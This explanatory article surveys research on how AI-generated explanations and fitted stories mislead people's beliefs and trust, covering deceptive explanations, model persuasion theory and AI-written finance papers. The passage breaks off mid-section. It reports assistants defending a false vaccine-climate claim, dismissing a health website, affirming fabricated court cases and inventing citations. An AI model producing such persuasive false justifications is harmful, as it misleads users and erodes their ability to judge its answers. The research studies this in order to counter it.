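# AI-generated explanations and stories that mislead human mental models

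## Explanations, mental models and reliance: the basic ideas

AI chatbots and assistants usually give reasons with their answers, and people tend to accept an answer more readily when it comes with a reason. This is useful when the answer is right. But a language model, the kind of program behind these assistants, produces text by predicting which words are likely to come next, and it can write a fluent justification for a false claim as well as a true one. Researchers in psychology, human-computer interaction and economics study how these justifications affect people's understanding of the world and their judgement of the AI systems.

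In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) imagine a person who reads on social media that "vaccine production is the leading cause of the climate crisis". The news is recent and a search turns up little, so the person asks an AI assistant. The assistant answers that the headline is right, because vaccine production relies on lyophilization (freeze-drying) and chromatography (a way of separating mixtures), which give off carbon monoxide. Vaccine makers do use both processes, but there is no evidence that either causes significant greenhouse gas emissions. When the person turns to a public health website, the assistant replies that the site is too limited and that leading climate scientists support its account.

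Much of the technical detail in this answer is true, but it doesn't support the conclusion, and an ordinary reader can't quickly check whether it does. Danry and colleagues call a justification a deceptive explanation when it presents a false claim as true or a true claim as false, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. In their experiment with news headlines, such explanations shifted beliefs more than incorrect true-or-false labels without explanations did.

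### Two mental models

A mental model is a person's working picture of how something behaves and why. The person in the vaccine case has one model of the world (how factories make vaccines, what heats the climate) and another of the assistant (which questions it tends to get right). Either can be wrong without the other being wrong. Someone may know that chatbots make mistakes and still come away believing that freeze-drying warms the planet. Another person may reject that story but continue to trust the assistant about chemistry in general.

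*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal et al., 2019) defines a person's mental model of an AI system as a function m: x → {T, F}. The function assigns T to an input x if the person trusts the system to get that input right, and F if not. On this definition, a person with a good mental model knows which inputs the system gets right, and a general feeling of trust or distrust is a poor substitute for that knowledge.

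People seem to find it hard to judge what an AI system can and can't do well. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people tend to overestimate how well AI agents perform relative to themselves. They also expect an agent that is good at one thing to be good at another, and they keep this expectation after seeing evidence against it. The expectation fits current AI systems badly, because a system can fail at tasks people find easy while succeeding at tasks people find hard. Researchers call this pattern a "jagged frontier".

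Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested how people learn from errors. They showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for chances to use the tool themselves, and each success paid 50 cents. The average bids were 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. If the tool had kept succeeding at the same rate, a chance would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. Participants who saw more failures bid less, but the difference was smaller than the record alone would justify. They also had to write the tool's instructions, and may have doubted their ability to do that well or disliked the risk. Bids did not differ significantly between participants who saw failures on simple diagrams and those who saw them on complex ones.

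A reader impressed by the chemistry in an explanation may both believe the claim and think better of the assistant. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found a similar effect with models that are now old. Longer explanations made people more confident that an answer was right, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy.

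### Three meanings of "explanation"

Part of the difficulty is that the word covers several things, each with its own test.

Research on "explainable AI" mostly uses "explanation" to mean a report of how a system reached its output. Standard tools such as LIME and SHAP estimate how much each part of an input contributed to the output. Such a report is accurate if it matches the system's computation.

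An explanation can also be an argument that the output is true. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) explicitly use this sense in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, where an explanation is the detail that supports an answer's correctness, which may not be why the model gave that answer. A step-by-step derivation in mathematics is a good argument if the steps are valid, regardless of how the model produced them.

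An explanation can also be a causal story about events, such as the claim that a factory process emits a gas and the gas heats the climate. The test of such a story is whether changing the supposed cause would change the effect. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) calls a story coherent if its steps fit together, and grounded if its causal claims correctly predict what happens when someone acts on them. In experiments on tuning a compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions), language models often chose settings that worked but misidentified the reason. When choosing the settings that govern how a machine-learning system trains, they often diagnosed the problem correctly but failed to fix it. Their explanations read equally coherently in both cases. These results show that coherence is weak evidence of a true cause, though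 two technical tasks are a narrow base for a general law. Chacón Sartori also borrows the philosopher Peter Lipton's distinction between "lovely" explanations, which are elegant and satisfying, and "likely" ones, which are probably true, and argues that training on what people find compelling favours the lovely kind.

In the earlier example, the assistant said the headline is true "because" vaccine production gives off carbon monoxide. The grammar of that sentence allows a reader to take it as the assistant's reason for answering as it did, as evidence for the headline, or as an account of what heats the climate.

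The way a language model produces text makes the confusion worse. As Sarkar (2024) explains in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, when a user asks why a model produced an output, the model runs again and predicts a likely continuation, which takes the form of a justification because the user asked for one. The model generates this second text as it would any other output, with no special access to the process behind the first. Asking for the answer and the explanation in one request does not change this. Sarkar's example is the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. They had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT whether they were real, and it replied that they were and could be found in the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis.

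Sarkar concludes that a model's self-explanations cannot reflect the underlying process at all, but the argument does not support so strong a claim. Ordinary text generation does not force an explanation to match the computation, but a match is still possible, and experiments are needed to find out how often self-explanations are unfaithful. A model can certainly give reasons for either side. Danry and colleagues had GPT-3, an early language model, continue both "This is true because" and "This is false because" for the same headlines.

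A *post hoc* explanation is one produced after the result is known. It may or may not describe what caused the result. In their multiple-choice experiments, for example, Steyvers and colleagues first identified the option to which the model assigned the highest probability, then prompted the model to explain that option. The explanation therefore played no part in the choice. People do not seem to trust explanations less for this reason. *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024) reports that participants who compared several responses placed more trust in those with an explanation, especially a post hoc one, though they rated false explanations lower.

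### Empty reasons and the feeling of understanding

Papers on AI explanations still cite a psychology experiment from the 1970s on whether giving a reason makes people more likely to agree to a request. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, asked 120 people at a university copying machine to let them go first. Some people heard only the request, some also heard a real reason ("because I'm in a rush"), and some heard an empty one ("because I have to make copies"), which Langer and colleagues called "placebic", after the placebo. For a small favour, 9 of 15 people agreed to the bare request, 14 of 15 to the empty reason and 15 of 16 to the real one. For a large favour, 6 of 25 agreed to the bare request, 6 of 25 to the empty reason and 10 of 24 to the real one. Langer and colleagues inferred that people follow a script, complying when a favour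 comes with a reason, until the favour is large enough to make them think.

The evidence for this is thin. The effect of the empty reason is a difference of five people between groups of fifteen. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2024), in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, pooled the small and large favours and got agreement rates of 37.5% with no reason, 50% with an empty reason and 62.5% with a real one. The gain from an empty reason is then 12.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 11, so it could easily be noise. Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, tested different wordings at copying machines and did not replicate the result. People complied less with "because I don't want to wait" than with "because I feel really sick", which suggests that they were listening to the reason. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes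 mindful and sometimes not. That claim is much weaker than the popular version, in which any reason will do. Danry and colleagues cite the study in something close to the popular version. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), a paper on AI explanations, keeps the condition that people attend to content once something prompts them to.

Tests of the idea on AI have had mixed results. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) used a prototype food recommender and found that empty explanations may earn about as much trust as real ones, but it had only thirty participants in three groups. In *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues), people judged whether Eurovision songs had won or lost, and fewer followed the AI when it gave bogus explanations than when it gave none. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations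 on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that weak explanations led people to underestimate an image classifier's accuracy. So people do react to how good a reason seems, which makes the copying machine experiment a poor parallel for language models, whose reasons are seldom empty. The freeze-drying story has plenty of content, and a reader who pays close attention to it may be more impressed as a result.

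A better-supported finding is that people overestimate how well they understand how things work. Rozenblit and Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. Gaviria and Corredor (2024) describe the procedure in *Understanding, fast and shallow*. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's account, and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

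Other researchers have reproduced the drop many times, but its cause is unsettled. The most obvious explanation is that people discover gaps in their knowledge of the zipper, though the exercise may shake their confidence generally. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) report three preregistered experiments in which trying to explain one thing also lowered people's ratings of their knowledge of unrelated things. After struggling to explain a zipper, for example, people reported knowing less about how snow forms. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* raises a further possibility, that people mistake knowing how to use a device for knowing how it works. Practised chatbot users could easily make this mistake.

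The kind of explanation matters too. *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* found that people who had to explain in detail how a policy would work lowered their estimates of their own understanding and took more moderate positions. Listing reasons for their preferences had neither effect, so people can argue for a policy without noticing the gaps in their understanding of how it works. In all these experiments, the illusion weakens when people have to produce an explanation themselves, which they don't have to do when an AI assistant provides one.

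Some evidence suggests that AI explanations increase people's feeling of understanding. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports that adding text from a language model to visualizations of an AI system's decisions raised people's ratings of how well they felt they understood the system, and that these higher ratings partly accounted for higher trust. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites work by Chromik and colleagues in which users felt they understood an AI system after reading its explanations, but then did poorly at predicting its decisions in new cases.

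### Reliance and overreliance

People's beliefs about an AI system are hard to observe, so experimenters often measure what people do with its advice. Reliance is following the advice, overreliance is following it when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. How much a person relies on an AI system is different from how well they can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

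Suppose someone answers ten true-or-false questions with advice from an AI system that is right on six and wrong on four. Because there are only two options, the person scores a point by following right advice or rejecting wrong advice.

| What the person sees | Right advice followed (of 6) | Wrong advice followed (of 4) | Total followed | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 4 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
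| Answers with persuasive explanations | 5 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| Answers with cues that expose errors | 5 | 1 | 6 | 8 |

With persuasive explanations, the person follows the system eight times instead of six but still scores six, because one extra piece of right advice gains a point and one extra piece of wrong advice loses a point. With cues that expose errors, the person still follows the system six times but scores eight. The share of right advice followed minus the share of wrong advice followed is a simple measure of how well the person tells right advice from wrong. It is 17 percentage points in the top row, 8 with persuasive explanations and 58 with the error cues. Steyvers and colleagues make a similar distinction for confidence, between calibration (whether confidence matches how often the answers are right) and discrimination (whether people are more confident in right answers than in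 wrong ones).

The result is different when the system is more accurate. Suppose it is right on nine questions out of ten, and the person at first follows six of the nine right answers and rejects the wrong one, for a score of seven. If explanations then lead the person to follow all ten answers, the score rises to nine, but the person no longer tells right advice from wrong. That is a good trade for trivia, but a worse one if the question the system gets wrong is about a medicine, because the person will no longer catch the mistake.

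## Why a false story that fits the data can beat the true one

People can change their minds without learning any new facts. When an estate agent tells buyers that houses in a neighbourhood are expensive because of the schools, the buyers may already know about both the prices and the schools. The agent adds only the link between them. Schwartzstein and Sunderam call this model persuasion in *Using Models to Persuade* (2019; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2021), where a "model" is an interpretation of data. Their theory explains when a false interpretation will win against a true one. It assumes that both sides have the same facts and that the persuader cannot alter them, whereas most earlier economic work on persuasion asks which facts a persuader will reveal.

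### The adoption rule

The theory has a persuader and a receiver, who both see the same data, such as a company's past results. The receiver wants to know something the data bear on, such as the company's chance of success next year. Economists call this unknown the state of the world. The receiver starts with a prior, which is a probability for each possible state, and with a default interpretation, which is how they would read the data if nobody proposed another reading. The persuader then proposes an interpretation. The receiver adopts it if it makes the observed data at least as probable as the default does:

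∫ π_m(h | ω) dμ₀(ω) ≥ ∫ π_d(h | ω) dμ₀(ω)

- h is the data (the "history").
- ω is a possible state of the world, and μ₀ is the receiver's prior over these states.
- π_m(h | ω) is the probability of seeing exactly these data if ω is the true state and the proposed interpretation m is correct.
- π_d(h | ω) is the same probability under the default interpretation d.

Each integral averages these probabilities over all the states, weighting each state by how likely the receiver thought it was beforehand. The average is the interpretation's fit, written Pr(h | m, μ₀) for the proposal and Pr(h | d, μ₀) for the default. The receiver adopts the interpretation with the higher fit, or the persuader's proposal if the two are tied.

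The receiver then correctly updates the prior using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities based on evidence. Any mistake in the final belief therefore comes from the choice of interpretation.

### Two failures, then three successes

Suppose an entrepreneur's first two startups failed and the next three succeeded. An investor wants to predict the sixth. The investor knows nothing beforehand about the entrepreneur's success rate θ, and treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Suppose also that one constant rate really does govern all the startups, and that this true account is the investor's default. Its fit is

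∫₀¹ (1 − θ)² θ³ dθ = 1/60 ≈ 1.7%

With this prior, the forecast after S successes in K attempts is (S + 1)/(K + 2), so the investor gives the next startup a 4/7 chance of succeeding, or about 57%.

A persuader who wants the investor's money says that this time is different. On this account the entrepreneur changed after the second failure and acquired a new success rate, so only the last three startups matter. The fit of this story is

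∫₀¹ (1 − θ)² dθ × ∫₀¹ θ³ dθ = 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12 ≈ 8.3%

and its forecast is 4/5, or 80%. The false story fits five times as well as the truth, so the investor adopts it.

The constant-rate account has to explain both the failures and the successes with one number. A low rate makes three successes unlikely, and a high rate makes two failures unlikely. The persuader's story can use a low rate for the early startups and a high one for the later ones. The persuader also knows where the failures stopped, and can put the change exactly there. The same formulas give the results for every possible date of change:

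| Story | Fit | Forecast for the next startup |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate (true) | 1.7% | 57% |
| Change after the first startup | 2.5% | 67% |
| Change after the second | 8.3% | 80% |
| Change after the third | 2.8% | 75% |
| Change after the fourth | 1.7% | 67% |

All four false stories fit at least as well as the truth, and all four make the entrepreneur look better.

Adding a change to a story improves its fit only when the data happen to look as if something changed. If the entrepreneur had failed twice, a single constant rate would have a fit of 1/3, while a separate rate for each startup would have a fit of only 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Random data often look as if something changed, so Schwartzstein and Sunderam expect false stories to do especially well in fields such as finance, where outcomes are close to random.

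One of their examples is Jim Collins's business book *Good to Great* (2001). Collins picked 11 companies whose shares had done exceptionally well for 15 years and looked for what set them apart. The share returns available at the time were 8 times as likely if these companies had made a lasting leap as if their average return had never changed. In the nearly 20 years after publication, the companies did slightly worse than the market. With those years included, the leap story fits the data 25% worse than an unchanged average return does. The book was still a top-five business bestseller in 2016–2017.

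In January 2019 one firm advised buying Amazon shares because the price was near a "support" level, from which the firm expected it to rise. Another analyst looked at the same price chart and advised betting on a fall. Schwartzstein and Sunderam calculate that the support story makes the price history four times as likely as a random walk does, largely because the firm drew the support line after seeing the prices.

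### How far a story can move a belief

The adoption rule also limits persuaders. Suppose Pat thinks an investment fund has a 20% chance of being good, meaning it will beat a cheap index fund. Pat will invest if that chance reaches 50%. The fund had high returns last year, and a broker wants to use those returns to persuade Pat to invest. By default, Pat assumes that good funds have high returns 75% of the time and bad funds 25% of the time.

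| Interpretation | Chance of high returns if the fund is good | Chance of high returns if it is bad | Fit | Resulting belief that the fund is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pat's default | 75% | 25% | 35% | 43% |
| "High returns prove the fund is good" | 100% | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| The broker's best story | 100% | 18.75% | 35% | 57% |

The broker would like to say that high returns prove the fund is good. But Pat thinks good funds are rare, so if only good funds had high returns, high returns would be rare too. That story has a fit of 20%, against 35% for the default, so Pat rejects it. The broker is more persuasive if he says that some bad funds also have high returns. If he says 18.75% of them do, the story fits as well as the default, and Pat's belief that the fund is good rises to 57%, which is enough to invest.

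The general limit follows from Bayes' rule. If μ̃(ω) is the receiver's new belief in state ω, then

μ̃(ω) / μ₀(ω) = π_m(h | ω) / Pr(h | m, μ₀)

The numerator on the right is a probability, so it cannot be more than 1. The ratio of new belief to old therefore cannot be more than one divided by the fit. This holds for every state, including the one whose probability grows by the largest factor. That largest factor is called movement. A persuader can reach the limit exactly by claiming that the data were certain to occur in that state, and by scaling the probabilities for the other states to match. So for any belief the persuader wants to produce, the best-fitting story that produces it has

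fit = 1 / movement

If a story makes the data look unsurprising, the receiver learns little from the data and has little reason to change their mind. A story that makes the data look highly informative also implies that the data were unlikely.

To be adopted, the story must fit at least as well as the default. Combining the two conditions gives the limit on what a persuader can achieve:

μ̃(ω) ≤ μ₀(ω) / Pr(h | d, μ₀)

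For Pat this is 20% divided by 35%, or 57%, the same figure as before. If Pat had started out thinking that only 10% of funds were good, the default's fit would be 30% and the limit 33%, so no story about last year's returns could get Pat to invest.

The limit is looser when the data are surprising under the default. Suppose returns can also be "very high", and Pat expects these in 15% of good funds and 5% of bad ones. Under the default, very high returns leave Pat 43% sure that the fund is good, just as high returns do, but they are much rarer, so the default's fit falls to 7%. The broker can then say that very high returns prove the fund is good. That story has a fit of 20%, so Pat adopts it and becomes certain of it.

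In the entrepreneur example, the limit allows a forecast of 99%, well above the 80% that "this time is different" achieves. To reach 99%, the persuader would have to claim that entrepreneurs with a success rate above 59/60 always begin with two failures and three successes, and that nobody else ever does. This story fits the data exactly as well as the truth, but no investor would take it seriously. Real persuaders will therefore usually fall short of the limit. How far short depends on which stories a receiver is willing to consider. The theory takes that as given, which limits how well it can predict what a particular person will believe.

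The limit also holds only if the persuader cannot change people's priors just by asserting something. Schwartzstein and Sunderam show in their *Online Appendix* that otherwise a persuader could produce any belief, by saying that the belief was reasonable from the start and that the data were inevitable. They suggest this may happen when people have not thought about a question enough to have a prior. For example, most people have probably never considered whether freeze-drying vaccines heats the climate, though they may have views about what does. The limit differs between people because it depends on each person's prior and default, so persuaders can gain from tailoring private messages.

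### Ambiguous and unambiguous data

In this theory, more data can protect people from false stories only if the data are unambiguous. A presidential candidate's long career is ambiguous because supporters and opponents can both build stories from it. A candidate's age of 29 is unambiguous in this context because someone that young cannot become US president.

Ambiguous data help the persuader because any particular long record is improbable, even under a correct interpretation. Suppose each year's result is a coin toss under the default interpretation. Any particular three-year record then has a probability of 1 in 8, and any particular ten-year record 1 in 1,024. If the receiver initially gives a claim a one in a thousand chance, a story can raise that belief to at most 0.8% after three years. After ten years there is effectively no limit, as long as the receiver will consider the story.

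Schwartzstein and Sunderam also find this effect in simulations with a more limited set of stories. The persuader can claim only that the most recent coin tosses count, and chooses how many. The receiver starts out believing the truth, that every toss counts. The longer the record, the more the persuader inflates the receiver's estimate on average, because a longer record gives the persuader more chances to find a favourable run. The effect occurs only if the number of available stories grows with the data. If the persuader can only choose whether to drop the first one, two or three tosses, the effect disappears as the record gets longer.

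Unambiguous data have the opposite effect. The receiver reads them correctly whatever the persuader says, so they act like a change in the receiver's prior before the persuader begins. Suppose an unambiguous fact about the fund lowers Pat's estimate of the chance that it is good from 20% to 10%. The broker then cannot make the sale, as in the earlier example with the pessimistic Pat. For any given false belief, enough unambiguous data will prevent the persuader from inducing it. But if the unambiguous data leave several states possible and the receiver will consider any story, enough ambiguous data can still let the persuader induce any belief about those states.

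### What the theory assumes

The theory assumes that receivers can judge a story they hear but, apart from their default, do not come up with stories themselves. Schwartzstein and Sunderam compare them to a comedian's audience, who know whether a joke is funny but could not have written it. This assumption seems reasonable for a patient reading test results, but less so for someone with experience of the subject. The theory also assumes that the persuader can find a story that fits the data, which takes skill for a person and much less effort with a language model.

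Receivers also have no prior view about which stories are plausible, and judge them only by fit. This accounts for much of the false story's advantage in the entrepreneur example. Suppose the investor thought that only one entrepreneur in ten ever changes in the way the persuader describes, and that the change was equally likely to come after any of the first four startups. The average fit of the four stories is 3.8%, still more than twice the fit of the truth. But allowing for how rare such changes are, the investor would put the odds at about four to one in favour of the constant rate.

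Receivers do not discount a story because it comes from a biased source. Schwartzstein and Sunderam cite evidence that people respond too little to an adviser's incentives. They also analyse a version of their model in which biased persuaders' stories must pass a stricter test of fit. Scepticism can backfire in that version, because receivers tend to respond less to all data and can still be misled.

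Finally, receivers ignore that the persuader chose the story after seeing the data. The persuader put the entrepreneur's change where it would best fit the data, whereas a prediction made in advance could have failed. Social scientists make similar mistakes when they search data for patterns, and experimental economists only recently began to register their hypotheses publicly in advance.

The main results also hold in versions of the model where receivers are wary of biased sources, or where they average several stories instead of picking one. These versions still assume that receivers ignore the fact that the source chose its story after seeing the data, which Schwartzstein and Sunderam call a crucial assumption. A receiver who fully allowed for this would be much harder to mislead.

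### Do people adopt the story that fits better?

*Narrative Persuasion* (Barron and Fries, 2024) tested the theory in online experiments. In one version, 180 participants played investors and 180 played advisers for ten rounds. In each round, an investor and an adviser saw whether an invented company had succeeded or failed in each of the past ten years. Both knew that the company had changed its chief executive once and that its chance of success was constant under each chief executive. Neither knew when the change happened or what the two success rates were.

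The adviser sent the investor three numbers: the year of the change, the old success rate and the new one. The investor then estimated the new rate, and a more accurate estimate gave them a better chance of a £3.75 bonus. A third of the advisers did better if the estimate was high, a third if it was low, and a third if it was accurate. Investors knew these proportions but not which kind of adviser they had.

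The adviser's message changed investors' estimates even though everyone knew that the adviser had no extra information, a situation in which standard theories of strategic communication predict no effect. Compared with investors whose advisers wanted accuracy, investors gave estimates 4.0 percentage points higher when their advisers wanted a high estimate and 5.6 points lower when their advisers wanted a low one. In a separate version with another 360 participants, advisers knew the true rates, and the shifts were 5.1 and 6.4 points. These effects are modest on a scale from 0 to 100, though the advisers were ordinary participants who could send only three numbers.

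To test whether fit made a message persuasive, Barron and Fries added a computer adviser and had investors choose between its message and the human adviser's. The computer always gave the true current success rate. In some rounds it supported this with the best-fitting year of change and old success rate, and in others it picked these two numbers at random. When the computer's supporting numbers fitted well, investors were 7.8 percentage points less likely to choose the human's message. The computer's claim about the current rate was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the supporting story.

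In one round the computer's message was the complete true account, and investors chose the human's story over it 49% of the time, about what chance would produce. Some of the human advisers were trying to be accurate. The result therefore shows that the truth had no clear advantage, but not that false stories beat it.

Advisers also behaved much as the theory predicts. In an example from Barron and Fries, the company's success rate fell from 66% to 50% after year six. An adviser who wants a high estimate could say the rate rose from 33% to 72% after year three. The investor's estimate of the rate under the old chief executive doesn't affect anyone's pay, but claiming a low one makes the rise fit the record. On average, advisers who wanted high estimates did claim higher current rates and lower past rates than those who wanted low estimates. When advisers saw that a competing message fitted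 the data well, they sent better-fitting stories and made less extreme claims.

Investors' choices changed more gradually with fit than the adoption rule implies. Under the rule, a story's chance of adoption jumps from 0 to 100% as soon as it fits better than its rival. Barron and Fries measured fit on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best possible fit for the data, and estimated that an increase of 0.1 raises the chance of adoption by about 3 percentage points. On their estimates, a story with the worst possible fit would still be adopted over one with the best about one time in five.

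They also tested whether an explanation makes a claim more persuasive. They showed the same advisers' claims to 360 new investors, half of whom saw only the claimed current rate while the other half also saw the supporting numbers. On average, the explanation made no difference. Compared with no explanation, the worst-fitting explanations left investors about 3 points further from the adviser's claim, and the best-fitting ones brought them less than 1 point closer. These explanations were only pairs of numbers, though, without the detail or fluency of written reasons.

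Three further versions changed the conditions that, in theory, make people persuadable. In one, investors were told what their adviser stood to gain. In another, they were asked to form their own account of the data before seeing the adviser's message. In the last, advisers knew the true rates but couldn't see the company's record, so they could not fit a story to the exact data. Investors whose advisers had a conflict of interest gave estimates that were off by about 15 points on average, and none of the changes reduced this error by a statistically significant amount.

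Telling investors about the conflict did make them more sceptical and reduce their error when the adviser lied. But about 30% of the messages from advisers with a conflict were true, and investors seem to have discounted some of those too. The result with the hidden record is harder to explain with the theory, because hiding the data should have made misleading stories fit worse. In 2025 Barron and Fries registered *Narrative Persuasion 3*, a follow-up that adds an explicit warning that some advisers may bias their messages.

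People also choose stories for reasons other than fit. A 2024 survey by Barron and Fries describes an experiment in which Ambuehl and Thysen asked people to choose between causal explanations of the same data. About 40% of the student participants ruled out explanations that did not match the data. The share was much lower in a sample of the general public. Other participants chose the explanation that promised the highest payoff, or the one whose recommended action cost the least.

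## How language models make fitting stories cheap

Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory leaves open how hard it is to find a story that fits the data. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (Wojtowicz, 2024) treats the search as a computer science problem and analyzes how quickly it gets harder as the number of facts grows. The result helps explain why persuasion has taken so much effort, but it is a weak basis for predicting how AI will change that.

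### Choosing which facts to mention

Wojtowicz's persuader knows some facts and decides which of them to mention. The problem has four parts:

- π is the receiver's prior over the possible states of the world.
- E is the claim, meaning the set of states in which it is true.
- F₁, …, F_N are the facts, each of which rules out some of the states.
- p is the level of belief the persuader wants to reach.

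The question is whether some selection R of the facts would lead a receiver who hears only R to believe the claim E with probability at least p, that is, whether π(E | R) ≥ p for some R.

Suppose one of ten equally likely suspects stole a laptop, and three of the ten are cleaners. A persuader wants to convince the owner that a cleaner did it, which starts out 30% likely. The thief had a key. Four suspects have keys and only one of those four is a cleaner, so this fact lowers the probability to 25%. The thief was also in the building on Sunday. Four suspects were there, again including only one cleaner, so this fact alone would also lower it to 25%. But the only suspect who has a key and was there on Sunday is a cleaner, so the two facts together prove the claim.

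The persuader therefore can't score the facts one by one and keep the best. In the worst case, they have to try combinations, and N facts have 2^N combinations, which is about a thousand for ten facts and a trillion for forty. Checking a finished selection is much easier, because the receiver only has to divide the probability that the claim and the selected facts are all true by the probability that the selected facts are all true.

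Wojtowicz proves that this problem is NP-complete. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that finds solutions quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The usual way to prove that a problem is this hard is to translate another NP-complete problem into it. Wojtowicz translates exact cover, which asks whether some of the subsets in a given list together contain every element of a set S exactly once.

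The translation creates two states for each element, a first copy and a second copy, plus one extra state z in which the claim is true. Each subset becomes a fact that rules out the first copies of the elements outside the subset and the second copies of the elements inside it. The persuader wants certainty (p = 1), so the chosen facts must rule out every state except z. They rule out all the second copies if the chosen subsets cover S. According to Wojtowicz, they rule out all the first copies only if no two of the chosen subsets overlap.

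That last step is a mistake. The first copies all disappear whenever no element belongs to every chosen subset, which is a weaker condition. For example, with the subsets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}, the three facts together leave only z. But there is no exact cover, because any two of these subsets overlap.

The theorem is still true, and can be proved using set cover, another NP-complete problem. Set cover is the problem of deciding whether some k of n subsets together contain every element, where k is less than n. In the proof, each element is a rival to the claim, and each fact rules out the rivals in its subset along with a small part of the claim's own probability. There is also one minor rival that no fact can rule out. Each main rival has a weight of n, while the minor rival and each fact's part of the claim have a weight of 1. The persuader can then raise the claim's odds to n − k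 to 1 only by ruling out all the main rivals with k or fewer facts.

The gap in difficulty between finding a story and checking it may explain why people can judge a story but don't come up with it themselves, as Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume. Wojtowicz argues that choosing an interpretation of public data is equally hard, but the formal definition again treats interpretations as selections of facts, which is narrower than Schwartzstein and Sunderam's idea. Checking is easy only in the sense that a receiver can confirm that the facts they have heard support the claim. They learn nothing about the facts the persuader left out.

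Worst-case hardness applies to machines as much as to people, so the theorem gives no reason to expect that AI will make persuasion easy. But ordinary cases can be far easier than the worst one, as Wojtowicz acknowledges. If the facts are separate measurements and the claim is that the average is high, the persuader just reports the highest ones. In the example of the entrepreneur with two failures and three successes, the persuader had only four possible dates of change to try. The persuader also doesn't need the best possible story, only one that fits at least as well as the receiver's default. Language models can make it easier to find and write good enough stories in cases like these, but experiments are needed to measure how much easier.

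### Four theories for the same pattern

The clearest demonstration comes from finance, where researchers look for figures in company accounts, called signals, that predict which shares will do better than others. A paper on a new signal usually contains statistical evidence that the signal works and a theory of why. In *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, Novy-Marx and Velikov (2025) automated the two parts separately.

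Novy-Marx and Velikov began with the statistics. They combined accounting figures mechanically to get a long list of candidates, then put the list through a series of tests. A result is usually called statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time.

| Requirement | Signals left |
|---|---|
| All candidates | 31,460 |
| No duplicates, enough companies and at least 30 years of data | 17,074 |
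| Significant difference in returns when the signal sorts shares into ten groups | 7,102 |
| Still significant with stricter ways of grouping and weighting the shares | 640 |
| Still significant after allowing for six known influences on returns | 183 |
| Still strong when compared with closely related published signals | 96 |

These figures come from the 2025 working paper. In the published version, *Artificial Intelligence–Powered (Finance) Scholarship* (*Journal of Economic Literature*, 2026), 95 signals survived.

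Claude Opus 4.1, a language model, supplied the theories only afterwards. For each of the 95 signals, it wrote four complete papers, each with a different hypothesis and theory for the same result. The 380 papers took roughly 12 hours, or about two minutes each, according to Penn State's *AI can mass-produce finance research papers indistinguishable from human work*.

In the working paper, which used older models and three papers per signal, one model gave each signal a name that sounded like an economic concept. For example, it called the ratio of a company's current assets to its earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization "Operating Liquidity Margin". Another model then wrote an introduction of about 1,100 words, including 300 words that proposed economic mechanisms to justify the signal's predictive power and cited supporting studies. Most citations to well-known papers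 were accurate, but the model sometimes invented references when citing more specific or recent work.

Novy-Marx and Velikov listed the papers under the author name I. M. Harking. HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known", means presenting an after-the-fact story as if it had been a prediction. Explaining a result afterwards is not wrong in itself. Novy-Marx and Velikov give the example of Newton, who according to legend saw the apple fall before he had a theory of gravity. But Newton's theory also accounted for the planets and the tides, while a theory written to fit one pattern in share prices has passed no further test.

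Human researchers in finance do this too, and journal reviewers often ask them for an "economic story". Novy-Marx and Velikov cite work by Chen and colleagues in which signals from peer-reviewed papers kept only about half of their predictive power in later data, roughly the same as signals found by data mining alone. If so, the published theories did little to help researchers tell which patterns would last.

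The AI-written papers on a given signal all used the same statistics, which followed established methods, but offered different theories. Each theory makes the observed returns look likely, so fit gives a reader little reason to prefer one, even though they can't all be the main reason for the pattern. Someone who reads only one paper has no way of knowing that the others exist. How convincing the theories are is less clear. Penn State calls the papers nearly indistinguishable from human work, but the working paper reports no test with readers. Novy-Marx and Velikov were still planning to check whether the theories matched the data, and were considering asking finance professors whether the theories made economic sense.

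### When the theory has to come first

In *Can AI Do Financial Research?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) made an AI agent commit to a signal before testing it. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, could combine 66 accounting variables using 24 operations. In each round it proposed five signals, saw how they performed in US share data from 1963 to 2024, and revised its ideas. Eight seven-round searches produced 280 proposals in total.

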